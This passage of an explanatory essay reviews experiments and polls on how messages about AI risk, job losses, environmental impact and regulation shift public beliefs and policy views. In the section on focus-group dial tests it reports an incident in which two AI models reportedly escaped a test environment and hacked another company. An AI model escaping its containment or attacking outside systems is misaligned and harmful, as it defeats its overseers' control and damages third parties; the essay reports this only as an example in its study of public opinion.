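This answers only part of the critics' objection, because they also worry about what politicians, funders and companies pay attention to, which a survey of the public can't test. People filling in a rating scale don't have to choose between subjects, but a minister who can pass only one bill this year does.

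In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 97 Americans read excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI, one of which compared AI's future power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, the participants had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe.

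Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which divide the probability of the data if there was a change by its probability if there was none. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing, so both changes were very unlikely to be luck. The result was inconclusive for the question closest to extinction, whether humans might lose control of AI. The survey used different statements about control before and after the reading, which may have hidden a change or added noise. The study also had no comparison group that read something neutral, only the 97 people whose answers it tracked.

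In the main part of the study, 718 other people read neutral explanations of AI, half of them in humanlike terms, such as a model that "thinks" and "makes decisions". The humanlike wording made little or no difference to any of their views. A text's content about the dangers seems to matter more than humanlike wording, at least after a single reading.

### Fear and hope

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three explained that future AI systems might cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse them or because they get out of control. One article covered only the dangers, one emphasised promising ways of reducing them, and one began with fear and ended with hope.

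The frightening article raised people's ratings of existential risk most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 (extremely low risk) to 7, 9% of those who read the frightening article chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group. If the four groups were the same size, that is about 27 people compared with 6. The share who chose 1 was a third of the control group's.

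The order was different for regulation. People who had read any of the three articles were more likely than the control group to support a federal agency for AI, similar to the one that approves medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles could have been due to chance. An automatic summary on the forum where Johanna published the results states that hope creates greater support for regulation, but the data don't show this. The frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause on some AI development.

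Readers found the frightening article less credible, which weakened its effect on how risky they thought AI was. Those who expected regulation to work supported it more, which may be why the hopeful article did so well. But Johanna randomly assigned only the articles, so the explanations involving credibility and confidence in regulation rest on correlations. There was also only one article for each tone, so something else about the articles could have produced the differences, as another forum member pointed out. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

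Even so, the experiment gives campaigners and teachers a reason to decide what they want to achieve. The first article would suit someone who wants people to fear AI more, but helping people understand the dispute would take a fourth article explaining why some experts think the danger is small.

### A real incident instead of a warning

In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk on groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they were responding. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers a first round on 28 and 29 July and a second on 13 and 20 August.

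The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because the heads of AI companies, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a real incident. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026), OpenAI had announced in July that two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked another company. Most people in the groups hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious says the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" because a danger that had sounded like guesswork now seemed real.

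That is plausible, since people may wonder why someone who warns about AI keeps selling it. But Engagious changed other parts of the script between the rounds. It replaced the claim that AI is making people dumber, which few people believed of themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which people received much better. It also added an acknowledgement that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and people responded by naming films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Any of these changes could have made the message as a whole more persuasive.

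The two rounds also took place weeks apart, and a few horrified participants may have influenced the others in their focus group. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part or how large the effect was. To find out whether the incident caused the effect, researchers would have to give everyone the same script in the same week and randomly decide who hears about the incident and who hears the warnings.

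How much an incident should change someone's estimate is itself a matter of dispute. In terms of odds, the rule is

new odds = old odds × *L*,

where *L* is how much more likely the incident is in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. Take someone who starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If the incident is twice as likely in the dangerous world, the odds become 2 to 9, or about 18%. If it is equally likely in both, the estimate should stay at 10%.

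Some forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. A person who agrees might reasonably worry less after an incident that did limited damage and drew wide attention. The incident does show, though, that an AI system can break out of a test and attack a real company. Someone who thought this could happen only in films has reason to revise that belief, whatever they conclude about extinction.

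### How much, how long and who?

The measured changes are usually small. The 0.28-point change in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment was 7% of the scale's range. The AI Impacts arguments moved estimates by about 1% of the response scale and the Harvard event by about 6%, but neither had a comparison group that heard nothing about AI. By contrast, the chatbot that refuted psychology myths reduced belief by 39 points out of 100, but those people had been almost certain of something false, and the chatbot could give them a right answer.

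None of these experiments shows how long the changes last, because the researchers surveyed people only around the time they saw the message. The political conversations with chatbots described earlier kept 36–42% of their effect after a month. If the Harvard event's effect faded at the same rate, the 6.4-point rise would shrink to 2–3 points. That is only a guess, because some people will have read the book afterwards, while others will have heard the opposite case.

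Repeated messages may change beliefs more than any single message does. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on the subject, asks Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction in the next hundred years. In early 2023, 7% named AI without prompting, and a later survey found 24%. With 300 people in a survey, the margin of error on 24% is about 5 points either way, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the rise. But the rise can't be attributed to campaigners' messages, because over the same period hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots and AI became much more capable.

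People who know little about the subject seem to change their views most. At Harvard, the rises were largest among newcomers, and in Field's survey the experts hardly changed their views. Under the odds rule, one reason may be that people learn nothing new from an argument they have already heard, so *L* is close to 1 for them. Newcomers may also hear one side without knowing how the other would reply. Researchers could test how much of the change lasts by giving newcomers the best opposing case a week later.

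Political views may also matter, since the company heads' warnings convinced liberals more than conservatives in the focus groups. People's reasons for rejecting the danger may matter too. The most common reason in the 2023 survey about the extinction statement was that other problems matter more. Someone who thinks this could accept a higher estimate of the risk and still put climate change first. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the theme least likely to mobilise them.

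## Do changed beliefs change views on AI policy?

Campaigners who persuade people that AI is dangerous usually want them to support new laws as well. Whether people do so depends on how far the message moves their belief and on how much their view of the law rests on that belief. If a message moves the belief by *a* points, and each point of belief moves the policy view by *b* points, the policy view moves by

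*a* × *b*.

A message can fail because people don't believe it, or because they believe it but see no reason to change their political views. Research on political facts has often found the second kind of failure.

### Accepting a fact and keeping an opinion

*Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, by Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, reports two experiments from the 2016 American presidential campaign. In one, people read a news article about Donald Trump's claims of rising crime, and some versions added FBI figures showing a long-term fall in crime. On a five-point scale, where 5 meant crime had gone up a lot, Trump's supporters averaged 4.17 after the article alone and 3.31 after the article with the figures. Even when the article also quoted Trump's campaign chairman rejecting the figures, the average was only 3.62. But his supporters liked him about as much as before.

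They also rated the article as less accurate and less fair when it included the figures, so they seem to have accepted a number from a source they distrusted. In the other experiment, Trump supporters read right after a televised debate that unemployment in Michigan and Ohio had fallen, contrary to what he had implied. They corrected their beliefs, and five days later they were slightly less likely to say he had won the debate, but just as likely to say they would vote for him. Coppock (2023) describes the effects of fact-checks on attitudes to politicians as "minuscule at best".

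This isn't necessarily irrational, since the crime rate may be only one of many reasons someone supports a candidate. But that explanation is less convincing when the opinion is about the same thing as the fact, as with immigration.

In one survey, Americans guessed on average that 28% of the population was born abroad, when the true figure was 12%. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven experiments over 11 years in which some people were told the correct figure. Sides writes on the politics website Good Authority that in one experiment, estimates fell by 6 points among people who read the figure and by 11 points among people who first gave their own estimate and then saw it corrected. Neither group became more favourable to immigration.

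The researchers suggest that people may form a view of immigrants for other reasons and then guess a number that fits it. If so, the misperception results from the attitude, and correcting the number wouldn't change the attitude. Something similar may happen with AI. A person who already dislikes AI may be more likely to believe that every chatbot reply uses a bottle of water, and a more accurate figure wouldn't remove the dislike.

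Some information has a stronger effect. Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal report promising results from a fuller package of facts in *Does information change attitudes toward immigrants?*, and Sides describes a similar package that raised support for immigration. It covered how immigrants do economically and with the language, as well as how many there are. Perhaps people care more about what a group does than about its size. If so, facts about AI's effects would change policy views more than facts about how it works.

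### Forecasts of lost jobs

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment with 2,440 Americans. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in a wide range of professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group read no forecast. According to the study's abstract, in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the forecasts raised worry about unemployment when the researchers pooled the three groups that read them, but did not raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or job retraining.

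Forecasting that AI would take jobs sooner didn't worry people more. When each forecast was tested separately, only the one for 2060 raised worry significantly, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), perhaps because people found it more credible than a claim that AI would take their jobs within two years. This doesn't show that the 2060 forecast worked better than the 2026 one, because two effects of nearly the same size can fall on either side of the threshold for statistical significance.

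The forecasts hardly changed people's estimates of when automation would arrive. In the formula, *a* was small, so the experiment provides little evidence about *b*. People who didn't believe the forecast had no reason to want a new law because of it. Menon and Zhang call beliefs about automation "stubborn", but doubting one forecast from unnamed experts could also be sensible.

The study would also probably have missed a rise of two or three percentage points in support for a policy. If the four groups were about equal in size and people either supported or opposed each policy, a difference of up to 5 points between the pooled groups and the control group could be due to chance.

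### Statements from an invented politician

Battiston and colleagues studied a much larger sample, the 11,418 Americans, Germans and Italians who did badly on the question about how chatbots work. They randomly assigned people to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or none. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both to promote AI and automation and to protect workers.

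In the control group, 64% said politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and 45% were willing to sign a petition about it. The table shows, in percentage points, how the statements changed answers.

| Statement | Politicians should intervene | Mentioned job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
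| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

A few paragraphs did change views on policy, at least in general terms. But along with facts or forecasts, each statement described what a politician would do about AI, so some readers may have picked up the idea of intervention directly, without changing their minds about jobs. Readers also had to answer questions about the text correctly before they could continue, which few voters have to do after a speech.

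The question also mattered, because people can agree that politicians should intervene without having a particular law in mind. When Battiston and colleagues asked about nine specific policies, the optimistic, pessimistic and balanced statements all slightly raised support for regulating big technology companies, for redistribution and for education, by similar amounts. This suggests that reading about the subject at all made people a little keener on doing something. The statements' effects differed on some other policies. People who had read the pessimistic statement were keener to tax robots than people who had read the optimistic one, and the optimistic and balanced statements each raised support for innovation tax credits by more than three points.

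This makes the contrast with Menon and Zhang smaller than it looks. They asked about specific policies, so they may have seen the same thing Battiston's team saw when it asked about specifics.

### Petitions and polarisation

People could sign one of three real Change.org petitions, each matching one of the three statements, or sign none. None of the statements made people more willing to sign. The optimistic statement mainly made people less willing to sign the pessimistic petition, and the balanced statement mainly made them less willing to sign the optimistic one.

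About 43% of the sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did, or one in 14 of those who had said they would. The link came on the last screen of the survey, because the polling company didn't allow it earlier, so some of those who didn't sign may have just closed the page. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues couldn't tell which statement each signatory had read.

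They conclude that talking about AI reduces polarisation, which they measured by how often people chose the optimistic and pessimistic petitions rather than the balanced one. After the balanced statement, the balanced petition's share among those willing to sign rose by 6.1 points. Some of that rise comes from people no longer signing any petition. In the control group, roughly 16 in 100 people chose the balanced petition and 29 chose one of the others, so the balanced petition had a 36% share. If three or four of the 29 drop out and nobody else changes their choice, that share rises to 38 or 39%. This increase is close to half of the effect, even though nobody has become more moderate.

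The better evidence for convergence is that the statements mainly affected people who had disagreed with them. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs, while the other two prompted mentions of job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic. However, polarisation rose among people over 65, people who were neither working nor studying, and people whose jobs were highly exposed to AI.

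A couple of months later, 2,991 of the participants answered again, and the differences between the groups had disappeared. With a sample of that size, split into roughly equal groups, differences under 5 points could be due to chance, so an effect that had only halved might not show up. Donald Trump had also won an election and the German government had collapsed in the meantime, which may have affected the answers. Still, these results show no sign of a lasting change.

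### Clean buildings and hungry data centres

An experiment on AI's environmental impact allows a closer look at *b*, because it measured both the belief and the policy view and changed the belief substantially. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) surveyed 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI saves energy, for instance in buildings, and others read that its own electricity use rivals that of whole countries. The researchers attributed each text to either a scientist or a journalist, but the choice of source made almost no difference.

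The table shows the changes compared with people who read nothing. The scales for belief and for regulation run from −100 to 100.

| Text | Belief that AI is good for the environment | Support for regulating AI companies | Support for subsidising AI-run heating and cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.5 | −4.2 | +15.4 |
| Negative | −29.4 | +5.4 | −6.3 |

If the texts affected views on regulation only through the belief, *b* is about −0.2 in both rows (4.2/20.5 in the first and 5.4/29.4 in the second, with a minus sign because people who think better of AI want less regulation). Shifting someone's belief by 10 points would then shift their view of regulation by about two. That is a big assumption, because the negative text also made people 10.5 points gloomier about what AI would do to humanity, which may also have raised support for regulation.

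The effects on regulation are also shaky. Brodeur and colleagues predicted the direction of each effect in advance and used one-sided tests, which count only differences in that direction. The result for the negative text had a *p*-value of 0.027, which a conventional two-sided test would double to 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The result for the positive text was not significant even with the one-sided test.

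The positive text changed beliefs less than the negative text did, but it changed support for the subsidy more than twice as much. Brodeur and colleagues point out that the positive text was about energy efficiency in buildings, which is what the subsidy would pay for, while the negative text was about AI in general. This looks like the clearest hint in any of these experiments that changed beliefs affect views on policy when the policy is an obvious response to what people have just learned.

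Each text gave only one side of a real trade-off, so neither was a correction. People who read any of the texts rated themselves about 4 or 5 points out of 100 less informed about AI and the environment than people who read nothing. The researchers think many readers had never considered that AI might both save energy and use a lot of it.

### Jobs and children before extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper by people at campaigning and policy groups, argues that campaigners don't have to change beliefs if they can talk about something people already worry about. In its October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans each saw 15 sets of four short messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. The sets were drawn from 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction ranked last.

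A simple score for a message is the number of times people chose it as most compelling, minus the number of times they chose it as least compelling, divided by how often it appeared. Each question adds one to one message's count and subtracts one from another's, so the scores balance out around zero, and some theme has to come last even if every message is persuasive. The ranking therefore doesn't show that extinction messages fail to persuade anyone, or that the jobs messages would get anyone to write to Congress.

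Three messages per theme is also very few. One mental health message ("AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore") did so badly that it pulled down the whole theme, which would otherwise have scored around zero. Different extinction messages might have done better, although that theme did poorly in nearly every population group.

The ranking is better supported than the explanation for it. According to the paper, people push away reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth and struggle with dangers that have no counterpart in their own lives. The paper offers no direct experimental evidence that any of this happens with AI, a gap it acknowledges. Its focus groups also complicate its advice, because participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a political matter and tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

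For people mainly concerned about extinction, a bigger problem is that **a theme that mobilises people may not mobilise them for the rules that extreme risks would need.** Parents who are angry about a chatbot's effect on teenagers might be satisfied with age limits and parental controls, which would do nothing about a system that its developers can't control.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* concedes this. It expresses hope that the same outrage could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also apply to other dangers. It compares this to environmentalism, where worries about dirty air, wildlife and energy grew into a single cause. But it warns that campaigns could achieve only symbolic bans, or provoke industry into dismissing them as a moral panic.

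The experiments give mixed support to the hope that concern about one AI harm can spread to others. Reading about efficient buildings made Brodeur's participants more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, so they did seem to treat AI as one thing, which supports the hope. Battiston's results count against it. A statement about lost jobs made participants want politicians to act but didn't give them a clear preference for laws protecting workers, so it seems unlikely to give them one for safety audits. Someone who thinks the extinction risk is negligible may be happy for campaigns to cover only jobs and children.

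### When most people already agree

Messages may also fail to raise support for regulation because support is already high. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll by the research centre AP-NORC, in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that 65% of respondents, and 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Even among the few who expected AI's impact to be very positive, 43% agreed.

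Some questions draw even more support. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down.

Such a ceiling limits how much a message can raise support. In Battiston's experiment, 64% of the control group already favoured intervention, and the pessimistic statement raised support by 6.7 points, equivalent to winning over about 19% of the remaining 36%. If it won over the same share of the remaining 14% on a policy that 86% already support, it would raise support by only about 2.6 points. An experiment the size of Menon and Zhang's would probably be too small to detect that increase.

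Few people now oppose rules for AI in polls, partly because agreeing commits them to nothing. This leaves little room for support to rise, but that can't explain every failure to increase it. Universal basic income is far more contentious than safety standards, so support for it probably had room to grow in Menon and Zhang's study, but it didn't.

The missing factor may be salience, meaning how important people think an issue is compared with others. EconoTimes also reports an October 2026 AP-NORC poll in which people could name several issues as important to their vote. The economy got 85%, the cost of living 84%, health care 69% and AI 35%. On election day in November, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for everything else.

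If Quinnipiac and AP-NORC had surveyed the same people, between 21% and 35% of them would have supported the safety standards and also counted AI among the issues that mattered to their vote. (The lower figure is 86 + 35 − 100.) That is a lot of people, but far fewer than the 86% who supported the standards.

Politicians may see even less demand than there is. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% of senior congressional staff put AI and data centres among the three issues they thought would matter most to voters, while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living. Battiston and colleagues suggest that parties leave AI alone because it doesn't divide voters in a way that either side can use. Americans don't seem to think the parties offer much of a choice, either. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy.

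The exception is data centres. Quinnipiac found that 72% of Americans opposed having one built in their community, and PBS News' *how data centers became a major issue in the midterms* shows residents from Minnesota to New Jersey fighting them over noise, property values, electricity and water. AI became a campaign issue in these places only because of local data centres. This opposition may not help people who want rules on dangerous models, because a developer can respond by building somewhere else.

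### Do people who know more want different rules?

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. People who knew more about AI or thought it risky were more supportive of regulating it. Political ideology and trust in government made no difference.

The link with knowledge is a correlation, and people who worry about AI may read more about it. It also depends on how well surveys measure knowledge, and people's ratings of their own AI literacy barely predict their test scores. In Bryson Gillette's American quiz, high scorers were more likely to accept reasons both for and against developing advanced AI. In Battiston's experiment, people who knew little about AI responded to the statements much as everyone else did.

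Perceived risk seems to matter more to what people want. Lundgren and Tallberg had people choose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random. Proposals that put safety first beat those that put innovation first by 12 percentage points, and the preference was stronger among people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally. Similarly, in the Annenberg survey, 83% of those who expected AI to have a very negative impact said that the government had done too little.

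Knowing how chatbots work probably makes little difference to most views on AI policy. Learning that a chatbot composes its answers instead of looking them up, for example, gives people no reason to want more or less regulation. But a few beliefs about how AI works are relevant to particular rules. Someone who thinks a company can always switch off its AI has little reason to care whether the company publishes a model's weights, and someone who thinks a chatbot keeps a library of copied books may take a different view of copyright.

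None of these experiments corrected a belief of that kind and then asked about the rule that depends on it. Brodeur's subsidy result suggests that such a test would be the most likely to find a change in policy views. Researchers could tell a random half of their sample that nobody can take back a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, and then ask everyone whether companies should need permission to publish one.
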